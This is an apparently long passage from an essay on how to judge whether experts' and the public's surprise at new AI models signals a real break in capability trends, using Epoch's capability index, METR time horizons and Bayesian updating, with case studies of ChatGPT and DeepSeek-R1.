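# Whose surprise counts as evidence that an AI progress trend has broken

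## What surprise, a trend and a trend break are

A trend break in AI progress is a lasting change in the level or pace of improvement in AI systems, larger than the ordinary scatter of measurements would explain. People often infer one from surprise. When experienced observers say they did not expect a new system, readers conclude that progress has sped up. That conclusion is wrong if the observers had expected too little of a technology that was improving much as it had before.

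The last weeks of 2025 are a good example. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 models on 11 December. Many programmers used the new models through coding agents, programs in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote the following February that programming had changed "not gradually and over time" but in December. The writer and former software executive Paul Ford called November "a great surprise" in the New York Times. The programmer Simon Willison collected these reactions on his blog under a tag for the November "inflection".

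The same weeks look uneventful on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many AI tests. The record among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 when it came out on 11 December 2025, and the trend line that day was at 154.96. Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 and never held the record, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.06 six days earlier.

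There is a catch. Epoch AI fitted that line to data from September 2026, so GPT-5.2 Pro helped to determine the line it sits on. A fairer test is an extrapolation check, which asks whether a simple projection from earlier data would also have missed the result. A straight line through the eight record-setting reasoning models before GPT-5.2 Pro reaches about 153.9 on 11 December. The new model beat that by a little over one point, which is roughly how far the earlier eight typically fall from their own line. (The scores are still the 2026 versions, so even this check borrows a little from the future.)

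Karpathy was not necessarily wrong. Willison (2026) suggested that the models had become "incrementally better" in a way that crossed "an invisible capability line". Suppose, for illustration, that a programming job has twenty steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. A modest gain per step can therefore turn a tool that mostly wastes the user's time into one that mostly saves it. It may also be that coding ability jumped and the ECI diluted the jump by averaging over many subjects. The ECI is good evidence against a break in general capability that December, but much weaker evidence about coding agents.

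### Surprise, before and after the fact

An event is surprising to an observer who had given it a low probability. Its surprisal measures how surprising it is, and equals the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log_2 p$, in units called bits. Suppose Ada and Ben are asked in January whether any AI model will pass a certain exam by June. Ada gives it a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/64. A model passes. Ada's surprisal is 1 bit and Ben's is 6, the same as for a fair coin landing heads six times in a row. Both observed the same result, so Ben's five extra bits come from the lower probability he gave it.

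Surprise should be measured by the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed, because any exact score, such as 155.07, is improbable on everyone's view. A good forecaster should still expect some shocks. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so for a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 5% chance (4.3 bits) happen about one time in twenty, even when no trend has broken. How far such a shock should change anyone else's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the shock is if the trend broke than if it did not.

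All of this assumes that the observer stated a probability beforehand. Usually we have only reported surprise, a public statement of astonishment made once the result is known, which may not reflect what the person would have predicted. Hindsight bias reduces reported surprise, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it likelier than they did, and to feel that others should have seen it coming. Selection makes surprise look more common, because people who found a release unremarkable rarely write essays about it. Social pressure can also discourage people from reporting surprise. The data scientist Max Woolf, whom Willison quotes, complained that you can't describe how much better the new models are without sounding like a hype merchant.

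Karpathy's change of mind about AI agents was real, and it is better documented than most. In October 2025 he said that "they just don't work", as The Decoder recalled in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, and by December he was leaving about 80% of his coding to them. But his October remark was about the tools available at the time. We can't infer from it whether he would have given good agents by Christmas a 2% or a 40% chance, and we need that probability to compute his surprisal.

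The timing of reported surprise can also mislead. Willison (2026) reports in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the November improvement took a while to become clear, and that many people explored the new agents over the December and January holidays. Some of the apparent suddenness may therefore reflect when people had free time to try the agents.

### Trends and three ways of leaving them

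A trend is a regular path fitted to past measurements, together with a stated spread around it. The simplest version is a straight line,

$$y = a + bt + e,$$

where $y$ is the measured capability, $t$ is time, $a$ sets the level, $b$ is the slope or pace, and $e$ is the scatter of individual models about the line. Without some estimate of the size of $e$, "above trend" means very little, because about half of all models will be above it.

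Epoch AI estimates the spread by refitting its line to 500 resampled versions of the index and then adding the scatter of models around each line. This gives a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, which for 11 December 2025 ran from 152.27 to 158.88. The trend line does not reach 158.88 until late March 2026, so a model released on 11 December could have scored more than three months ahead of the trend and still fallen within the interval.

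A series can depart from its trend in different ways. The invented series below normally rises by two points a quarter, and each of the last three rows shows a departure that begins in the third quarter.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No departure | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 |
| Outlier | 100 | 102 | 110 | 106 | 108 |
| Jump in level | 100 | 102 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Change in slope | 100 | 102 | 110 | 118 | 126 |

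An outlier is a single measurement far from the path, after which the series returns to it. A faulty test or a company's unusually heavy spending on one model could produce one. After a jump in level, every measurement is six points above the old path, but the pace is unchanged. After a change in slope, the pace is different, so the gap from the old path keeps widening, reaching 18 points by the fifth quarter. Jumps and slope changes are trend breaks because they last, unlike outliers.

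These three rows are identical in the third quarter. On the day of a startling release, nobody can tell from the score alone which row applies, however surprised they are. Later releases make that clear. Real breaks can also combine these shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a candidate model with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, which allows both a jump and a new slope.

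A chart of record-holders includes a model only if it beats every earlier one, so after an outlier at 110, ordinary results of 106 and 108 would not appear. The chart would show a leap and then a pause, which is easy to mistake for a jump in level until the old trend passes 110.

### The two main yardsticks

Most AI benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests, stop being informative once the best models score near 100%. The ECI gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach from item response theory, a technique that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the central formula is

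$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ at once using only the scores, not release dates or computing power, and gives each model a 90% credible interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

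A benchmark's slope greatly affects how surprising a gain looks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Somebody who watches only ARC-AGI will see a leap, though the index has risen ten points, about eight and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

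The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those. Epoch AI advises interpreting only differences between models and relative changes in slope. It also warns that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field.

The equal steps come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would mostly preserve the ranking of models but could widen or narrow the gaps between them, and any measured change in slope depends on the size of those gaps.

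The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, particularly for risks from autonomous behaviour. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

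A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

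Horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point increase in the index corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon.

METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. For Opus 4.5, a comment on *How to game the METR plot* cites an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the average pace of 2019 to 2025.

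### The observers and what they know

The public learns about AI from product launches, news coverage and its own use. Most people encounter a capability only when it reaches a product they have reason to try, which can be long after it was first measured. Few have seen a chart of either yardstick.

AI researchers know the methods and unsolved problems of their own specialities in detail, but they may not know the aggregate measurements of AI progress. Researchers at universities also see other people's models only when everyone else does.

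People inside AI laboratories see their own models' results before release. According to the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic was using an early version of that model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Insiders know much less about what rival companies are about to release.

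General forecasters use public information and methods that apply to many subjects, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. Superforecasters are general forecasters with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions, but they may not have looked at the AI measurements.

Trend-tracking forecasters state numerical forecasts in advance by extrapolating measured series, so their surprise is the easiest to check. They still have to choose which stretch of the past to extrapolate, and Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how much the forecast depends on that choice. Time horizons on software tasks doubled every 212 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 118 days when counted from 2024. Starting from five hours at the beginning of 2026, the horizon would reach about 16 hours by the end of the year at the slower rate and about 43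 at the faster one. A measured horizon of 30 hours would then look high to a forecaster using the slower rate and low to one using the faster rate, though both had extrapolated the same series without error.

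## How a Bayesian should update on someone else's surprise

Forecasters can draw different trend lines through the same data, so someone who hears only that a forecaster was surprised learns very little. The listener also needs to know how often that forecaster is surprised when the trend has broken and how often when it hasn't. A Bayesian uses those two frequencies to update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

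### The odds calculation

Write $B$ for "the trend broke", $N$ for "the trend did not break" and $R$ for "the observer reports surprise". Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(B\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid B)\,P(B)}{P(R)},\qquad P(N\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid N)\,P(N)}{P(R)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(R)$:

$$\frac{P(B\mid R)}{P(N\mid R)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(R\mid B)}{P(R\mid N)}.$$

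The left side is the odds of a break after the report, and the right side is the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If an observer is astonished after every break but also after every ordinary release, the ratio is 1, so their astonishment is no evidence either way.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in ten notable releases breaks the trend. A general audience is astonished by 80% of the releases that break it and 60% of those that don't. Before each release, a forecaster who tracks the trend publishes an upper limit that the score should exceed 10% of the time if the trend holds. When the trend breaks, the score exceeds that limit half the time. Out of 100 releases, we should expect the following:

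| What happens | With a break (10) | Without a break (90) | Chance that the trend broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience astonished | 8 | 54 | 13% |
| Audience not astonished | 2 | 36 | 5% |
| Tracker's limit exceeded | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Tracker's limit not exceeded | 5 | 81 | 6% |

The audience's astonishment has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and raises the probability of a break from 10% to about 13%. The tracker's miss has a ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and raises it to about 36%. The audience reacts to more of the breaks than the tracker does, but its astonishment is weaker evidence because it also reacts to most releases that break nothing. Even if every break astonished the audience, the ratio would be only 1/0.6, and the probability of a break would stay below 16%.

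How much a miss should raise the probability of a break depends on what the tracker's 10% means. I have taken it to be the chance that a score exceeds the limit if the trend holds, which is right if the limit was drawn from the ordinary scatter around a line. But a calibrated forecaster might have allowed for breaks when setting the limit, so that scores exceed it 10% of the time overall. Half of those cases would then be breaks, and a miss would raise the probability of a break to 50%.

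### Ten reports or one

Surprise rarely comes from a single person. If ten people report astonishment, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, we can multiply the ratios if the reports are independent given whether the trend broke. This means that once we know whether it broke, one person's reaction gives no information about another's. The product is then $1.33^{10}$, or nearly 18, which would raise a 10% prior to 66%. At the other extreme, if all ten people are repeating one headline, their combined ratio is still 1.33, and the probability is 13%, the same as after one report.

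Most real cases lie between these, and closer to the headline than one might think. Suppose that half of all releases put a capability into a free product for the first time, whether or not the trend has broken. After those releases, each person is astonished 95% of the time if the trend broke and 90% if it didn't. After the others, the figures are 65% and 30%. Averaged over both kinds of release, each person is astonished 80% of the time after a break and 60% otherwise, as before. But the chance that all ten are astonished is now about 31% with a break and 17% without, a ratio of only 1.8, even though nobody copied anybody. Unanimous astonishment is mostly a sign that the product was free, so the probability of a break rises only to 16%.

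People can also give too little weight to several reports taken together. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people fail to see that two weak positive signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. If ten observers worked separately, on different tasks, and had different reasons to expect little, a Bayesian should come close to multiplying the likelihood ratios of all ten reports. The number of reports therefore matters much less than how many of them were reached independently.

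### Who speaks, and why

Most people who aren't surprised by a new model don't post about it. Imagine that 1,000 people try one, and that 800 of them are astonished if the trend broke and 600 if it didn't. One in five of the astonished people writes a post, but only one in fifty of the others does. Readers then see 160 astonished posts and 4 unimpressed ones if the trend broke, or 120 and 8 if it didn't. Astonished posts make up 98% of the total in the first case and 94% in the second, so finding that a randomly chosen post is astonished gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 in favor of a break.

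The number of posts would be more informative than their tone, since 160 is a third more than 120. But the reader would also need to know how many people tried the model, since a successful marketing campaign could easily increase that number by a third. A better method is to choose the observers before the release and ask all of them afterwards, including those with nothing to say.

Incentives can distort the reports that do appear. Someone who sells AI courses, or who gains followers by announcing that everything has changed, will sound amazed after almost any release. The listener should therefore raise both probabilities in the likelihood ratio towards 1, which brings the ratio towards 1 as well.

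A known sceptic has the opposite incentive. Suppose a sceptic admits to astonishment after 30% of breaks and 5% of other releases. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises a 10% prior to 40%, which is why a sceptic's conversion is so persuasive. The sceptic's usual lack of interest lowers the prior only to about 8%. But the 5% may be too low. A sceptic who has dismissed a steadily improving technology for years must eventually concede, and an ordinary release could prompt the concession. If sceptics often change their minds this way, the likelihood ratio is much lower than 6.

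### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian can't expect, on average, to be moved by evidence that has not arrived yet. In the illustrative table, the audience is astonished after 62 releases in 100, which raises the probability of a break to 12.9%. After the other 38 it falls to 5.3%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is

$$0.62\times 12.9\%+0.38\times 5.3\%\approx 10\%,$$

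which is the prior. Writers on Bayesian reasoning call this conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. It follows that anyone who treats amazement as evidence for a break must treat a shrug as evidence against one. Many commentators do only the first.

The same discipline applies to forecasts. A forecaster's median is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If the medians are fair and the forecasts are independent, the chance that eight or more results out of nine come in on the high side is

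$$\frac{9+1}{2^9}=\frac{10}{512}\approx 2\%.$$

If the forecaster's medians are instead so low that results exceed them 80% of the time, the chance of eight or more high-side misses is 44%. That is about 22 times the chance if the medians are fair, so the record is evidence that they are too low.

Repeated misses in one direction should first lower our opinion of the model behind the forecasts. One early trend break could produce all nine misses, but only if the forecaster kept using the old path after several results had landed above it. In that case the forecaster's model is at fault, even though the trend did break once. A series of new breaks, each arriving in time to spoil the next forecast, could also produce the misses, but that is hard to believe if breaks are rare.

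The earlier misses should also change how much we update on the next one. Suppose a new break would push the tenth result above the forecaster's median 95% of the time. If results would exceed that median half the time without a new break, the miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If they would exceed it 80% of the time anyway, the ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. This forecaster's surprise is then nearly as uninformative as the general audience's, because both are often surprised even when no trend has broken.

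The 2% figure holds only if the nine forecasts are independent. Forecasts about the same year are not, because one unusually productive year could push all nine results up together. Misses spread over several years count more against a forecaster, but people who follow the measurements can also miss repeatedly, as the title of Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows.

### The extrapolation check

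When an observer is surprised, either the trend broke or the observer's expectations were off the trend to begin with. Both explanations predict the surprise, so how loudly the observer expressed it doesn't help distinguish them. Checking a simple extrapolation of the data available at the time does help, because it should be about right if only the observer was off the trend, but will often miss if the trend broke.

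In the illustrative example, suppose the audience is astonished but the score stays within the tracker's limit. The score lowers the probability of a break from 10% to 5.8%, and multiplying the odds by the full 1.33 for the astonishment raises it only to 7.6%. A listener who hears the amazement and then looks at the chart should therefore think a break is less likely than before the release. If the score had exceeded the limit, the same calculation would give 43%.

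Even these figures overstate how much the audience's astonishment should count. They are calculated as if astonishment and the score were independent given whether the trend broke, but high scores are part of what astonishes people. Once the listener knows the score, the audience's reaction adds evidence only to the extent that the audience saw something the score leaves out. The programmers of December 2025 may have seen such a thing, and the right response is to repeat the check on a series that measures coding agents.

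Choosing the extrapolation after seeing the result can easily spoil the check. The analyst should fix the data series, the past period and the shape of the curve before the result is known, or else report several reasonable choices together. If those choices disagree, as Cotra's two doubling times can, the check is inconclusive, and an observer's surprise can't make it conclusive.

The check also misses half of all breaks in the example, because the first score stays inside the limit, so a pass makes a break less likely but doesn't rule one out. A failed check could still be due to an outlier.

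### Carlsmith on predictable updating

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed in others and in himself. When a new model comes out and people try it, some who had been calm about AI become much more worried that it will cause a catastrophe, even though many of them had expected AI to improve. If you think a much better model is probably coming, and you know that trying it will make you more worried, your current estimate of the risk should already reflect some of that worry.

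Carlsmith's example uses a future model that you think has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should be

$$0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 10\%=42\%.$$

You can predict with 80% confidence that your credence will rise. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

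The mistake is to imagine the model only vaguely. Someone might guess that seeing a scary-smart model would put their probability of a catastrophe at 20%, and so answer 18% today, but then jump to 50% when the model arrives. This person can agree to a trade that they will later consider a loss. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Today they would agree to sell it for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart, because they expect to value it at $20 then. When the model arrives, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

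Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he saw such systems, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

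The argument comes with a useful limit. For any hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}\le\frac{P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If you thought there was a 50% chance of a model at least this impressive, its arrival can at most double your probability of anything. If someone starts with a 10% probability that the trend has broken and thought such a model more likely than not, its arrival alone can't raise that probability to 20%. If they then say a break is nearly certain, they either had other evidence or did not really expect the model.

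The argument does not by itself show that people who keep revising upwards are irrational. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow. Each year's result is either high or low, and the chance of a high result is 80% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. If progress is in fact fast and three high results arrive in a row, the observer's probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. All three revisions are upward, and all three are correct. The observer could not have predicted them, because at the start a low result was more likely.

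A good learner becomes less surprised with each similar result. This observer thought the first high result 32% likely, the second 50% and the third 68%, so the surprisal falls from 1.6 bits to 1 and then to about 0.6. Someone who is just as surprised by the third result as by the first has not been learning from them, and Carlsmith is right to worry about that pattern.

His case is weaker when a release reveals more than the expected capability. People may also learn how the model fails, how cheaply it runs or how experts respond to it, and any of these could justify a revision that the score alone would not. He also allows that the earlier estimate may have been wrong. Someone who once gave a careless 1% should not keep a new estimate low to look consistent. First-hand experience can also distort an estimate. People with a fear of flying give a crash a higher probability once they are on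 the plane, and they have no reason to adopt that figure beforehand.

### How far a belief should move

Carlsmith's limit applies to a single jump. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a constraint on a sequence of changes. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability $p$, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the kind of evidence.

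The proof is short. Let a belief go from $p$ to $p'$. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p').$$

The expected value of $p'$ is $p$ by conservation of expected evidence, so the right side is zero on average. The same result holds over any number of steps, because we can add them up.

Suppose a commentator's probability that AI progress has accelerated goes from 0.5 to 0.8 after one release, back to 0.5 after a disappointing one, and to 0.8 again after a third. The movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is $3\times 0.3^2=0.27$. Uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$, has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The commentator's movement is three times what that reduction would warrant on average.

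One such path is weak evidence, because the equality holds only on average and honest evidence sometimes conflicts. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Our commentator would have to go from 0.5 to 0.8 and back twelve times to exceed that. Evidence from many questions or many people is much more informative.

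Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful. In a large sports betting market, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by less than 5%.

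This test is good at detecting beliefs that swing back and forth, but it isn't designed to detect a steady drift in one direction. A Bayesian's belief can legitimately climb in tiny steps for a long time. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day, and whose chances improve slightly with each day without one. Counting the misses, as with the nine forecasts, is the better test for observers of AI who are always surprised in the same direction.

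How surprised someone is also depends on how often they check the evidence. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, calculates that a belief moving from 50% to certainty in steps of one percentage point would need about 2,500 steps, or nearly five a week for ten years. Lawrence, a commenter, objected that steps of ten points would need only 25, and that if all the evidence came in one decisive event, there might be no large steps until then. Both patterns are consistent with the same total movement. Measurements of AI capabilities, though, arrive every few weeks, and someone who checks them once a year will experience a year's ordinary progress as a single large shock.

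### Weak evidence and strong evidence

A listener who knows the odds formula still has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people systematically misjudge this. They told 500 online participants that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in mirrored proportions. Participants saw the suit of one card and stated the probability that it came from each deck. By changing the proportions, the researchers could make the card almost worthless as evidence or very informative.

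If 60% of the cards in one deck and 40% of those in another are diamonds, drawing a diamond from one of them should raise the probability that it is the first deck from 50% to 60%. Nearly all participants updated in the right direction, but the size of their updates varied too little with the strength of the evidence. They treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. They went from overreacting to underreacting when the first deck was about 64% diamonds, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.8.

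The explanation that Augenblick and colleagues offer is that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their estimate towards something middling. In their fitted curve, a signal whose true strength is $S$ (the logarithm of its likelihood ratio) has an average perceived strength of

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}.$$

We can apply this curve to the invented audience and tracker, though card draws are very different from AI releases. The audience's ratio of 1.33 becomes about 1.41, and the tracker's ratio of 5 becomes about 3.5. Starting from 10%, a typical participant would go to 13.5% instead of 12.9% after the audience's astonishment, and to 28% instead of 36% after the tracker's miss, so most of the error comes from underrating the tracker.

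The finding also held in less artificial settings. When 500 basketball fans judged a team's chance of winning, they overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 index of large American companies also moved too much when the outcome was far off and, in most of these markets, too little near the end.

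In a 2023 draft of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues also describe a treatment in which participants could pay to see up to three cards. When the cards were too weak to be worth the price, most participants still bought at least one. When the cards were strong and buying all three was best, 81% bought fewer. It seems a similar mistake to read another dozen first impressions of a new model when one could compare its score with a published forecast.

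People don't always overreact to an accumulation of weak evidence. In the card experiments, participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, which fits Piccione and Rubinstein's point. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, find that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong signals. People's reactions also depend on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information and found that they underreacted when inferring a hidden state but overreacted when revising a forecast. Judging whether a trend has broken means inferring a hidden state, while predicting the next model's score means making a forecast, so the same person could easily be too cautious about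 the first and too excited about the second.

### Observers without stated priors

One objection is that real observers have no explicit priors. A programmer who calls a new model astonishing did not write down a probability the month before, and would have to invent one if asked now. Carlsmith jokes about someone who asks for the probability that the next president will be a potato, is told first one in $10^{50}$ and then one in $10^{40}$, and accuses the speaker of an almost impossible update, when the speaker was only making up numbers.

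The listener can update without knowing the observer's prior, although the objection does rule out calculating the observer's surprisal. The odds formula uses the listener's own prior and the listener's estimate of how often this kind of observer reports astonishment when a trend has broken and when it hasn't. A record of past reactions is enough to make that estimate. If a columnist called eight of the last ten releases astonishing, and most of the ten were close to trend, the listener knows that another report of astonishment from that columnist will be weak evidence of a break.

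If we have few records of how an audience reacted to past releases, we can estimate with ranges. Suppose we think the audience is astonished after 70% to 100% of breaks and after 50% to 70% of other releases. The likelihood ratio is then between 1 and 2, which moves a 10% prior to between 10% and 18%. Even at the top of that range, the audience's astonishment should not persuade anyone that a break is likely.

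## Public surprise at product releases

The invented audience in the last section was astonished by 60% of ordinary releases. Nobody has measured the real figure, but three releases that drew strong reactions have usable measurements to compare with those reactions. ChatGPT amazed people in November 2022, DeepSeek-R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, and GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025.

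The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which also lists METR's time horizons. Epoch AI calculated these scores with an earlier edition of the ECI than the one used for the December 2025 scores quoted above, so some differ by up to a point.

| Model | Date | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 36 seconds (a 2023 version) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
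| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 27 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |

### ChatGPT, November 2022

ChatGPT has no row in the table because its underlying model was not new. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that it had made ChatGPT by fine-tuning, or further training, a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. It used the same methods as it had for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. The main addition was a set of practice conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides.

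Programmers could already use such models through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send text to a model and receive its reply. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike of OpenAI said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT launched. His colleague John Schulman said ChatGPT's raw ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially from that of its predecessors.

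This makes the extrapolation check unusually easy. Someone who forecast no progress at all between March and November 2022 would have been about right on ChatGPT's capability. The time horizons agree. GPT-3 had a horizon of 9 seconds in May 2020, and at one doubling every 212 days that would have grown to about three minutes by the launch, well above GPT-3.5's 36 seconds. (Both measures are rough this far back. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5's ECI runs from 104 to 122.)

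The change was that anyone could now use the model for free in a browser, by typing a question and then a follow-up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told Lex Fridman that usability, not the underlying model, had mattered, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

OpenAI's staff were surprised too, but by the demand for ChatGPT rather than its abilities, which they had already seen. Some of them ran a betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week, and Willison (2023) quotes a report that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. The company had shelved the chatbot that autumn before reversing the decision, and its president, Greg Brockman, recalled in a Forbes interview quoted by Willison (2025) that "none of us were that enamored by it".

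In January 2023, Altman was still puzzled by the public's surprise at ChatGPT. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he describes the step from GPT-3's release on the API to ChatGPT as an incremental update that "should have been predictable". He could understand the reaction to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because most people had expected creative work to be the last thing AI would take on. With ChatGPT, he had assumed that enough people had already tried the model, and he said OpenAI had kept urging others to build a chatbot. A commenter on the transcript objected that OpenAI had long prohibited most interesting uses of chatbots, which, if true, helped make ChatGPT's arrival sudden.

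I think the time since people last looked at AI mostly explains public surprise at product releases. At eight ECI points a year, roughly the pace before 2024, someone who last tried an AI system three years ago sees about 25 points of progress at once. A free product gives millions of people their first look in the same month, so they are all surprised at about the same time, and this resembles a single jump in the technology.

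The public was right that AI had become much better than it had thought, but it would have been wrong to infer that progress had just sped up. GPT-4, released in March 2023, a year after GPT-3.5, scored 7 points higher, slightly less than the usual gain for a year. Epoch AI's best estimate for when progress later accelerated is April 2024, with a 90% interval that begins in March 2023, after ChatGPT's launch.

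### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Anyone can freely download its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million on training V3, the model R1 is based on. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, then fell by about 17%.

A share price is better evidence of surprise than a post, because investors had bet money on their earlier expectations. But those expectations were about Nvidia's profits. The fall in Nvidia's share price makes sense if investors thought a Chinese company had broken the trend in the cost of AI, and that cheaper AI would need fewer chips.

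Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected both ideas. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained its Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so a model of equal quality should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was also somewhat worse, by what he generously put at a factor of two on the same cost curve. Multiplying the two factors gives

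$$4 \times 2 = 8,$$

so a training cost eight times lower than the American one would have been "on trend".

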